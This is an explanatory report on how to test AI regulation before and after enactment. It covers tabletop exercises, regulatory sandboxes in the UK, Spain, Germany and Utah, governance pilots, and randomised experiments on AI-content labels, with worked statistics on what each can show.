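Whoever writes a tabletop exercise always decides some of what happens in it. In Lamparth's game, the president used the AI weapon in the second turn whatever the teams had advised, and it misfired. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes other games in which players' choices cannot change the plot. Researchers can compare groups because they all face the same situation, but players never suffer the consequences of a bad decision. Reddie and colleagues call this trade-off a trilemma because realism, ease of analysis and player engagement are hard to achieve together.

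Even small design choices can affect the results of an exercise. Reddie's team built a game about nuclear escalation on an invented map. Players treated the large country at the top as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither had a label. If a game uses real countries instead, players may caricature them. When a facilitator decides the results of each move, as in Intelligence Rising, the facilitator's theory of how the world works influences the outcome.

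The scenario clearly influenced the results of RAND's robot exercise. The researchers chose to emphasise the risk that people lose control of AI, told players in the second turn that this had happened, and then recorded that players wanted a way to attack a rogue AI. Wanting this was reasonable in that scenario, but it is not evidence that the scenario is likely or that such a weapon should come before other preparations.

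A game can also go wrong in many other places. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), a study of how professional wargames fail, divides a game into ten elements, including its objectives, rules, participants, analysis and audience. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that other teams build their own games about the future of AI so that researchers can compare the results. A finding that recurs in games designed by different teams is much more convincing than one that recurs only when different people play the same game.

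### What an exercise can show about a rule

Tabletop exercises are good at finding missing powers and delays in a proposal. Suppose players test the consent rule for voice-cloning software. The regulator's team may discover that it can fine a company but can't demand its consent recordings. The bank's team may have evidence that privacy law stops it from sharing. The regulator may need six weeks to appoint an inspector, by which time the gang has moved to other software. One run is enough to find such a problem, and it doesn't matter much whether the players were typical, because officials can check the problem against the law the next day.

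The same exercise can't show how often any of this would happen. If the gang's team switches to free software in three runs out of four, that doesn't mean three-quarters of real fraudsters would. It also can't show how much money the rule would save or cost, because the person playing the software company loses no real customers by agreeing to a check. Those numbers have to come from elsewhere. RAND sometimes combines exercises with other methods. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five exercises, interviews and a literature review to work out what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks.

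If players find no serious flaw in a rule, a reader should become only modestly more confident that it works. Suppose, for illustration, that players find a serious flaw in 70 percent of the rules that don't work and in 40 percent of those that do, since determined players can find something wrong with most rules. A reader who gave the rule a 40 percent chance of working would raise that to 57 percent if the players found no serious flaw and lower it to 28 percent if they found one. A supporter who writes an easy scenario can make it likely that players find no serious flaw in any rule, and that result is then almost no evidence that the rule works. An exercise is most useful when players do find a flaw, because the drafters can fix it and run the exercise again.

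### Running it with and without the rule

RAND plans something close to a comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating the robot scenario with players who can quickly identify the attacker, to see whether this helps them. *Wargaming as a Methodology*, by Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), develops the more general idea of running wargames as experiments. For the consent rule, a comparison could work like this:

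1. Researchers write one scenario about a wave of cloned-voice calls, in two versions. In one the consent rule is in force, and in the other the regulator has only existing fraud law. Someone who opposes the rule checks both versions.
2. They decide in advance what to measure, such as whether the regulator cuts off the gang's software by the third turn and how much the gang steals.
3. Four teams play the software company, the regulator, a bank and the gang. The gang scores by stealing money and may use any method it likes. The company scores by making a profit, so that checks cost it something.
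4. Researchers assign groups to the two versions by lot.
5. The facilitator settles the consequences of each move from a table written beforehand, and uses the same table in both versions.

Step 5 is the weakest because somebody has to write the table. If that person assumes that a consent check stops half of all cloning attempts, the rule will look effective however the teams play. Researchers should therefore trust what the teams chose to do, such as switching software, more than the amount stolen.

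They would also need many runs. The table assumes 12 players per run and an event that happens about half the time, such as the gang switching software.

| Runs of each version | Players needed | Gap that chance alone can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | about 44 points |
| 26 | 624 | about 27 points |
| 50 | 1,200 | about 20 points |
| 100 | 2,400 | about 14 points |

The second row is the size of RAND's whole series of 52 runs. Even if RAND had used them all to test a single rule, it could have detected only a large effect. A legislature with the money for ten runs would learn more by using the first few to look for holes in the rule, redrafting it, and then inviting new players to try to break the new version.

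## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test actual products, often on real customers, whereas a player in a tabletop exercise can only guess what a company would do. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, announced the first sandbox, for financial technology (fintech) companies. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

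### How a sandbox runs

1. **Application.** A firm describes its product and what it needs from the regulator. Doctronic, an American company with an AI health assistant, sent the state of Utah a ten-page proposal that included its own safety protocol.
2. **Selection.** The FCA looks for products that are genuinely new, would benefit British consumers and need the regulator's help. It has admitted about 25 firms per round, with two rounds a year.
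3. **Testing plan.** The firm and the regulator agree on goals, a timetable, methods and safeguards, such as a limit on the number of customers.
4. **Supervision, with or without a waiver.** At the FCA, a case officer helps each firm with the paperwork and the firm reports regularly. Some regulators also agree not to enforce a particular rule during the test.
5. **Exit report.** FCA firms write a final report after six months. Under the EU AI Act the regulator writes it, and the firm can use it as evidence that its product complies with the Act.

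### Complying with a rule or waiving it

Regulators use the word "sandbox" for two different schemes. Suppose a country already requires voice-cloning software to check for consent. In a compliance sandbox, three companies build the check with the regulator's help, and officials learn which clauses confuse engineers. In a waiver sandbox, the regulator excuses the three companies from the check and watches whether fraudsters use their software more than other companies' software.

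A compliance sandbox can show that a rule is unclear or impossible to follow, but not whether it is needed, because no participant is exempt from it. A sandbox can test that only if it waives the rule for participants (a waiver sandbox) and someone also measures what happens at firms that still follow it.

A waiver sandbox can test a new rule, even though a regulator can only waive a rule that exists. Regulators usually attach conditions to a waiver, and those conditions are a draft of a replacement rule. For example, if the three companies may skip the consent check as long as they put a traceable mark in every recording, the sandbox tests a proposal to replace consent checks with traceable marks.

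The AI Act's sandboxes are compliance sandboxes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, a participant that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for violations during the test, but must still compensate anyone it harms. The FCA's sandbox is also mainly a compliance sandbox. Firms receive a restricted authorisation that lets them serve a few customers, and a case officer helps them work towards full authorisation.

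### Capital raised in the UK sandbox

The best evidence on outcomes comes from the FCA's sandbox. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied whether entering it helped fintech start-ups raise money (*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, 2020). The FCA accepted 118 firms in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019, and the researchers had usable data on 56 of them.

Researchers compared firms that had entered the sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with firms that would enter in a later cohort. The FCA chose both groups, which removes much of the difference between companies that get into a sandbox and companies that don't. The researchers also matched 54 of the firms to 158 that never entered but were similar in age, location, industry and the gender of their chief executive. In both comparisons, firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital. Their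 chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 6 percent.

The 15 percent figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. A firm that raises money 50 percent more often, in deals of the same size, raises 50 percent more money. The 15 percent figure comes from a formula that adds 1 to every amount before taking its logarithm, because firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of quarters and zero has no logarithm. Cornelli and colleagues also found a positive effect with other statistical methods, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

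Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts but concluded that the sandbox firms' success was due more to the FCA choosing stronger firms than to the sandbox strengthening them. They matched 38 sandbox firms to 38 fast-growing start-ups of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms raised money in 17 percent of quarters and the matched start-ups in 13 percent, but the sandbox firms did no better after entry than before.

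The two results differ less than they appear to. Cornelli's team found a rise of 3 percentage points after entry. Hellmann estimated a drop of 1.4 points, but the margin of error runs from a drop of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. Cornelli's result is well inside that range, so Hellmann's study was too small to confirm the effect or rule it out.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that more start-ups appeared in an industry two to three quarters after a firm from that industry entered the sandbox. Newcomers may have copied solutions that the regulator had already accepted, but the same pattern could appear if the industry was already becoming fashionable.

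### Funding is not consumer safety

Neither study measured whether customers were safer. Investors pay for expected profit, which a firm can increase by serving customers well or by hiding fees. Cornelli and colleagues write that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that the funding gains were largest for small, young firms, which outsiders find hard to judge, and smaller for firms whose chief executive already knew financial law. They interpret this as a sign that the sandbox reassured investors and made regulation easier to navigate. The published version of their study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and patented more. Survival does not show that customers benefited, since a company can survive for years while its customers lose money.

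A study of the sandbox's safety would compare complaints, losses and compensation per customer at sandbox firms and at similar firms outside it. The study would evaluate the sandbox but not the financial rules, because firms in both groups need the FCA's authorisation and comparing them can't show what would happen without that requirement.

### Spain's twelve systems

Spain opened the first sandbox for the AI Act in 2025. It received 44 applications and admitted 12 high-risk systems. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, describes Spain as the most advanced member state.

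The programme had three phases: officials and experts trained the companies in their obligations, the companies analysed and adapted their systems, and the organisers checked whether the systems complied. In December 2025 AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published 16 guides on meeting the Act's requirements, which companies can use until the official technical standards are ready. When the sandbox closed on 12 June 2026, 11 of the 12 systems had completed it.

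The official announcement, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026), credits the sandbox with developing and improving the guides, but the ministry did not list any of the improvements. Readers therefore can't tell which passages were added because a company ran into a problem. Officials could have shown this with little effort by publishing the first draft of each guide beside the final one.

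The ministry also reported no measured outcomes, such as hours of work, cost, or errors that companies found and fixed. Hours would have been especially useful because the cost estimates for the AI Act were based on 343 hours of work for a hypothetical average system, and Spain had 11 real systems that had gone through the requirements. Companies with free expert help may need less time than others, but even a figure that was too low would have given lawmakers something to check the estimate against.

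The sandbox did influence Spanish law in one respect. The AI bill that the government approved on 26 May 2026 allows more sandboxes and requires the authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in them. This is a lesson about running sandboxes, and it doesn't show whether the high-risk rules are any good.

### Germany's simulation

In May 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator of networks such as telecommunications and energy, began a seven-month rehearsal of an AI regulatory sandbox with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. Two medical-device companies took part. The Bundesnetzagentur published the final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, in April 2026.

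Both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data that met the legal requirements, so nobody tested the technology. Instead, the companies received advice and an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap. The main difficulty was the overlap between the AI Act, the EU's rules on medical devices and its data protection law.

This finding is useful to anyone drafting guidance, and it came from only two companies. The organisers also concluded that a sandbox should admit companies whose legal question matters to many others and is too hard for a lawyer to settle alone. The product should be developed enough for officials to test, while the company can still change it.

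The report concludes that sandboxes are effective if authorities choose suitable cases and run them as a structured learning process. Its evidence is two simulated cases without any technical testing, which can't support that conclusion. The organisers were also judging their own project, and the Hessian ministry funds the research centre that helped to prepare the report.

### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

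Utah runs a waiver sandbox in which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to relax a specific rule for a year, extendable once by up to another year. Under the agreement with Doctronic, which went live in January 2026, the company's AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce, for this one purpose, the law against practising without a licence, but injured patients can still sue.

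The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

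The company must report monthly how often its AI approves requests and how often doctors agree, and must report any harm it learns of. The agreement does not specify how often doctors would have to agree to count as success. It forbids the company to advertise its participation without permission, which helps prevent participation from serving as a stamp of approval, as it may have done for British firms raising money.

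The state published five months of results in May. Several of them appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*:

| The AI's decision | Share of requests | What the reviewing doctor thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | Agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information in 9% |
| Pass to a doctor | 28% | Agreed in 69% of cases and thought the AI too cautious in 31% |

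A second doctor then looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97 percent of the AI's renewals. The second review could only raise the rate, because nobody asked a second doctor to look for mistakes among the 91 percent that the first had approved. Neither doctor approved the remaining 3 percent of renewals, which is about 2 in every 100 requests.

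All the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review, which should reduce any sponsor effect.

More importantly, these results come from a period when the old rule still applied. A licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, so patients had the same protection as before. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but we would expect that if doctors were stopping the dangerous renewals. Even without those doctors, no serious incidents among 250 patients would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 80.

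The waiver will become a test when renewals go out without a doctor checking them first, and its value will depend on how many doctors review afterward. The agreement requires a review of every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes a plan to sample 10 percent of cases in that phase. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake once in 200 renewals and each patient has one renewal. Doctors who review all 1,000 would almost certainly see at least one mistake, while doctors who review 100 would have a 39 percent chance.

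The design also lacks a comparison group. Doctors make mistakes when they renew prescriptions too, and patients come to harm when they run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. The state could randomly assign half of the eligible requests to a doctor working without the AI, then compare side effects and gaps in treatment. The office acknowledges that it has no robust evidence of benefits yet and plans to collect more evidence in later phases.

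In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the scheme. They wrote that they had learned of it only afterwards and asked the state to suspend it. The state refused but later set up a joint working group. The dispute matters for the test's quality because people who expect a scheme to fail are good at naming the harms its organisers should measure.

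In October, before Doctronic's final report was due, Utah added three pilots. One lets AI issue initial prescriptions for acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). This is a bigger step than renewing a prescription a doctor has already written. The state did appoint outside evaluators for the new pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

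| Sandbox | Kind | Participants | Reported measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (FCA) | Mainly compliance | 118 firms in five cohorts | Capital raised, survival and patents |
| Spain | Compliance | 12 high-risk systems, of which 11 finished | None |
| Germany | Simulated compliance | 2 medical-device companies | None |
| Utah (Doctronic) | Waiver | 1 company | Agreement between the AI and the company's doctors, and reported incidents |

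### Who volunteers

Firms in a sandbox differ from the firms that a rule will cover. They are keener because they applied, and better advised because the regulator assigns them an expert who answers their questions. A regulator also watches what they do.

Selection widens the difference between firms in a sandbox and firms outside it. The FCA asks for a well-developed testing plan and safeguards for customers, so a careless company is unlikely to get in. The German organisers want companies to provide competent staff who have enough time. In Hellmann's sample, the sandbox firms averaged 19 employees before they entered, while the matched firms averaged 11. Marcelin notes that companies might also choose the EU country with the least strict sandbox.

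The regulator's help won't be available to everyone once the rules apply. The study behind the AI Act's cost estimates implied that Europe would have about 39,000 high-risk systems in 2025, and Spain's programme handled 12. Even if 11 of those 12 could comply with help from a team of experts, a small company working alone from the guides might still fail.

A waiver sandbox has a similar problem. Doctronic agreed to identity checks, monthly reports and reviews by doctors. If Utah repealed the waived rule without keeping those conditions, a less careful company could enter the market, and the pilot would provide no evidence about how its patients would fare.

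These differences make failure in a sandbox much more informative than success. If the best-prepared companies can't build a reliable consent check, the rest probably can't either. Success is weaker evidence because keen firms with expert help can comply with almost anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sandbox firms comply with 95 percent of the rules that work and 75 percent of those that don't. Someone who gave a rule a 40 percent chance of working should raise that estimate only to 46 percent after the firms succeed, but lower it to 12 percent after they fail.

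When a sandbox has more applicants than places, regulators can reduce selection bias by choosing participants at random. Spain could have checked all 44 applications for eligibility and then drawn lots. The companies that lost the draw would have been just as keen to join as the winners, so comparing the two groups would have shown what the sandbox itself contributed. With so few companies, the comparison would have detected only large differences, and the result would still apply only to companies that volunteer.

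### Learning instead of estimating

Supporters can reply to this criticism that sandboxes are meant to teach regulators, not to estimate a rule's effects. This is partly right. A regulator can discover that two laws contradict each other from one company's experience, without a comparison group, just as one tabletop exercise can show that a regulator lacks a power it needs.

Such lessons can be very specific. Hellmann and colleagues mention a British crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA on a way for investors to certify themselves, using short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

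A regulator that has learned something from a sandbox should be able to name the question, the answer, and the guide or clause it changed as a result. Spain's ministry reported that its guides had improved but did not say how. The German organisers could name the overlap between the three laws, but they say they could not work out how to get such findings to lawmakers. The authorities that run sandboxes are often at a lower level of government than the legislature, which for the AI Act is partly in Brussels.

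Utah has the clearest route from a test to a law. The Utah Code requires the AI office to report to a legislative committee before 30 November each year. The report must cover the findings from the sandbox and any legislation the office recommends because of them.

Some questions that regulators bring to a sandbox can't be settled by one good example and need a comparison. For instance, whether AI can safely renew prescriptions without a doctor depends on how often patients come to harm with and without the doctor. If a regulator claims to have learned the answer, readers can reasonably ask how it estimated that difference. Officials can avoid confusion by writing down before the test which questions need a comparison and which one good example would settle.

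### The 2027 deadline

The AI Act originally required every EU country to have a sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries, by 2 August 2026. In August 2025 Spain had the only one running, five countries were setting theirs up, and 16 had not announced any plans. An amending law moved the deadline to August 2027. When negotiators agreed on the extension in May 2026, Spain's was still the only sandbox running.

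Most of these sandboxes will therefore open three years after the law they might have informed, and even Spain's began after the Act was in force. Most will also open too late to shape the start of the high-risk rules, which now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027. A company that enters a sandbox at the August deadline and tests for six months, as British firms do, will finish two months after it has to comply.

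Lawmakers can still use the results for later amendments. National authorities must send the EU's AI Office annual reports on incidents, good practices and lessons from their sandboxes. But by the time those reports arrive, companies will have designed their products around the existing law, and those that have paid to comply may oppose changes that would have been easy to make in 2023.

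## Pilot programmes and randomised trials

A pilot programme can include more companies than a sandbox and doesn't need a case officer for each one, so its results may be closer to what would happen under the full rule. Whether a pilot can show that the rule reduces harm depends on what its organisers compare the results with.

### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

Suppose several American states want to try the consent check for voice-cloning software. The weakest design is a volunteer trial, in which companies that offer to take part run the check for a year while officials record what happens. If the check runs smoothly, officials will know that one can be built, but not whether it reduced fraud, because they don't know how much fraud there was before.

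In a before-and-after comparison, officials also measure fraud losses in the year before the trial, so they can rule out that losses were low all along. But losses might have fallen because banks began to delay suspicious transfers during the trial, or because legislators tend to act after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows a bad one.

A staggered introduction helps separate the check's effect from changes that happen everywhere at once. One group of states starts the check this year and a second group starts next year, so the second group serves as a comparison for the first. Suppose losses fall from $100 million to $80 million in the first group and from $60 million to $51 million in the second. The second group's losses fell by 15 percent without the check. If the first group's losses would also have fallen by 15 percent without it, to $85 million, then the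 check prevented $5 million of fraud. Officials can test this again a year later, when the second group starts the check and its losses should show an extra fall too.

Comparing states that volunteer to go first with other states shows a rule's effect only if fraud losses in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The volunteers may also be hiring more fraud investigators, which would have made their losses fall faster even without the rule. The same problem arises when one place adopts a rule early and others treat it as a pilot, as they have with New York City's law on hiring software.

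The strongest design is random assignment, in which officials draw lots to decide which states start now and which wait. The two groups then differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

That difference can be very large when there are few states. Suppose a typical state's losses rise or fall by about 15 percent from year to year for reasons unrelated to the check, and officials randomly assign ten states to each group. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 13 percentage points between the groups, so officials would probably fail to detect a 5 percent cut in losses. They would need about 140 states in total to reduce that gap to 5 points. Officials can get larger numbers by drawing lots among companies, banks or customers instead, but fraudsters can then move more easily from people the check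 protects to people it doesn't.

### Three AI governance pilots

In 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and transparency, and provided a checklist of questions that companies could ask about their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, more than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of the checklist from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Registered participants filled in an online survey, some organisations gave long interviews, and others sent comments through the European AI Alliance, an online forum.

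The feedback was mostly about whether the checklist was practical, what it covered, how it was organised and how it related to existing rules. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes the revised version, released in 2020. The revised checklist is shorter and clearer, lets users skip questions that don't apply to them, and separates legal obligations from recommendations.

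According to the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the pilot also found that existing laws already reflected a number of the requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. Officials who were about to draft the AI Act could use this finding to see where a new law would add something, but not to judge whether companies that answered the questions built safer systems.

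The second pilot tested a questionnaire on which organisations developing advanced AI would report how they follow a voluntary code of conduct agreed by the G7, a group of large economies. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, drafted the questionnaire and tried it out from 19 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations in 10 countries, including technology companies, start-ups, universities and consulting firms.

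The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) reports what participants wanted to change. Fourteen asked for fewer repetitive questions, thirteen for more flexible formatting, and twelve for clearer instructions. Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these were worried about publishing confidential information.

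The most important request, made by nine organisations, was for definitions of terms such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". If two companies define a significant incident differently, they will report different things and nobody can compare their reports. Senior officials in the European tabletop exercises had the same trouble deciding which attacks were serious enough to count as a crisis.

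The pilot could not test the effect of publicity, which is probably the main way the questionnaire would reduce harm. Its organisers kept the answers confidential so that participants would be candid, but answers to the final version were meant to be published. If public reports make AI companies more careful, it is by exposing weak practices to customers, journalists and rivals. A company that describes its weaknesses frankly to the OECD in private may be much less frank in public. The OECD launched the final version in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations could have reported.

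Singapore's pilot came closest to testing products. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began matching companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 17 companies and 16 testing firms from Singapore and eight other places took part. They worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Most of the applications served a company's own staff, and a person checked the output in 12 of the 17.

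The AI Verify Foundation's rules made this trial fairly realistic. Each application had to be in use or about to go into use, and an outside firm had to test how it behaved, not whether the company had followed a procedure. The organisers found that ready-made test questions were rarely suitable, so most testers wrote their own. Testers often used a second language model to grade the answers, because people can't check enough of them, and the organisers found that these graders needed careful calibration against human judgment.

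The executive summary doesn't include the number of faults that testers found or the number that companies then fixed. Either count would have been a step towards measuring harm. But the companies chose which risks to test, so a low count might have meant only that they had avoided the difficult ones.

| Pilot | Who took part | What the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|
| EU checklist, 2019 | More than 350 stakeholders | Problems with the questions, and gaps in existing law |
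| G7 reporting questionnaire, 2024 | 20 organisations | Requests to change the form |
| Singapore's testing pilot, 2025 | 17 companies and 16 testing firms | Which risks they tested, and how |

None of these reports measures harm or compares participants with organisations that did not take part. The EU and OECD pilots mostly measured ease of use, and Singapore's recorded working methods. The OECD wrote that its pilot was meant to "assess the effectiveness" of the draft, but companies will ask for a shorter form whether or not the form makes AI safer, so their feedback should hardly change a reader's estimate of whether the proposal works. A pilot deserves a likelihood ratio as high as 4, the figure in the first section's example, only if its organisers measure the outcome that the proposal is supposed to change.

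The EU's pilot had enough participants for a better test. Officials could have randomly chosen 175 organisations to get the checklist at once and given it to the other 175 six months later. In the meantime, they could have asked both groups whether they had found and fixed a problem in an AI system. With groups of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 percentage points, so officials would probably have noticed a large benefit.

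### Randomising one part of a rule

A legislature can rarely apply a whole law to randomly chosen people, but researchers can often randomly assign people to receive part of one, such as a warning, a form or a consent prompt. They have done this most often with labels on AI-generated content.

Several governments require labels on AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output, with four extra months for systems already on the market. It also requires professional users to disclose visibly when they use a deepfake, which is media generated or altered by AI that could pass for a real person, place or event. China and California have labelling laws too. All these laws rest partly on the assumption that people who see a label are less likely to be deceived. Researchers can test this by showing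 the label to a random half of a sample.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on warning labels, run with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading, either without a label or with one of several labels. People who saw a label believed the post's claim less, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. This is a modest effect, about enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to the 40th.

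In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. Labels stating only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people said they would share the post or respond to it. The AI Act requires disclosure that the content is artificial, which is closer to the "AI-generated" label.

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so the researchers could not find out what labels do to true posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged 24 posts, six of each kind:

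- a true claim with an AI-generated image
- a false claim with an AI-generated image
- a true claim with a human-made image
- a false claim with a human-made image

One group saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every AI-generated image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong for one in three posts.

The labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI-generated images, raising the share they correctly rejected from 82.1 to 84.9 percent. But people who saw labels also doubted more of the true claims that came with AI-generated images, and believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images. On a standard measure of how well people tell true from false, where guessing scores 0, the score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop is small and only just statistically significant, but labels meant to protect people from misinformation should raise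 this score.

A likely explanation is that viewers take a label to mean that the post is false and a missing label to mean that it is genuine, although the label only describes how the image was made. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports similar results from two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels reduced belief in political news posts even when the claims were true, and people who saw labels on some images thought the unlabelled ones more authentic.

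The effect of a label also depends on what the law is trying to prevent. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* and found that messages were equally persuasive with and without the label. A label can make someone doubt that a photograph shows a real event, but it doesn't weaken an argument. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults rated an article as less accurate when it had an AI label, but it found few wider effects. The representative sample matters because most earlier experiments used people who had signed up to take surveys.

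Judging by these experiments, a label law will probably make people a little more sceptical of labelled fakes, but legislators should not expect it to reduce the influence of AI-written propaganda. It may also make old photographs with false captions more convincing, so it would do more good on platforms where most deception involves AI images. The label's wording is worth testing before anyone writes it into law.

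### When most fakes have no label

In an experiment on labelling fakes, the researchers add the labels themselves, so the results show the effect of a label only when someone complies with the rule. Estimating what a law would achieve also requires evidence of how many fakes would carry a label.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured how labelling some images affects belief in both labelled and unlabelled ones. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief in an image by about 9.1 points on a 100-point scale, while seeing labels on some images raised belief in the unlabelled ones by about 1.9 points. The "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels had almost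 identical effects in this experiment, so the evidence about wording is mixed.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, measured how often platforms label AI-generated content. They examined 10,722 posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and had experts classify 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the deepfakes that the experts identified, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers also used ten popular AI tools to make images and videos that carried the standard hidden markings. When they uploaded these, the platforms labelled 61 percent of them.

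The two studies together give a rough forecast. If a third of fakes carry a label, belief in those drops by 9.1 points and belief in the rest rises by 1.9, for an average drop of 1.7 points.

| Share of fakes with a label | Average change in belief across all fakes |
|---|---|
| 100% | −9.1 points |
| 61% | −4.8 points |
| 33% | −1.7 points |
| 17% | about 0 |

At the labelling rate Rijsbosch and colleagues found, a labelling system would achieve less than a fifth of the effect the experiment suggests. If fewer than about 17 percent of fakes were labelled, the system would make fakes more believable on average.

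These figures are approximate. Belief in unlabelled images rose mostly for authentic ones, and the rise for AI images alone was smaller and statistically uncertain. If the true rise for unlabelled fakes is 1.1 points, the average drop at 33 percent is 2.3 points instead of 1.7. Creators may also have labelled some of the deepfakes themselves. The rise might be larger on a platform where labels are common and people expect them.

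The 33 percent figure doesn't measure compliance with the AI Act. The researchers collected the data around the time the Act's labelling duties began, and those duties apply to AI companies and professional users but not to the private individuals who post much of the content on social media. Platforms come under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which lists labels as one way to reduce risks but doesn't strictly require them. A legislator who had seen these numbers in advance might have focused on the platforms.

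Researchers finished several of these experiments before the duties took effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues wrote their paper partly to inform the code of practice that fills in the details of the AI Act's labelling rules, and they note that the EU doesn't plan to review the requirements until August 2028.

Experiments of this kind have limits that a larger sample wouldn't remove. The researchers asked participants to judge each post, but someone scrolling through a phone may not notice the label. The task took about ten minutes, and after months of seeing labels, people may ignore them or understand them better. Nobody in the experiment was trying to remove the label, but a real propagandist would.

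The same approach would work for one part of the consent rule. A voice-cloning company could ask a random half of its customers to have the voice's owner read out a random sentence, and the other half to tick a box. Researchers would count how many honest customers gave up under each version, and how many of the testers' fake recordings got through. They would learn which check is better, but not whether fraudsters would switch to other software.

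### Why pilots flatter

Even a well-designed trial can make the full rule look better than it would be in practice, because people choose where to run trials and which ones to publish.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, studied nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder letter. They collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that run such trials for governments. They compared these with nudge trials in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

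Nudges had smaller effects in large government trials than in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of this gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges tested. The gap therefore does not show that nudges lose most of their effect when governments use them on a large scale.

Suppose a reminder raises the share of people who renew a licence on time from 20 to 21.4 percent. In a trial with 200 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of about 8 points, so the researchers will find a statistically significant benefit only if luck inflates the gap to about 8 points or more. If journals print only the significant results, readers will think that reminders raise on-time renewals by at least 8 points.

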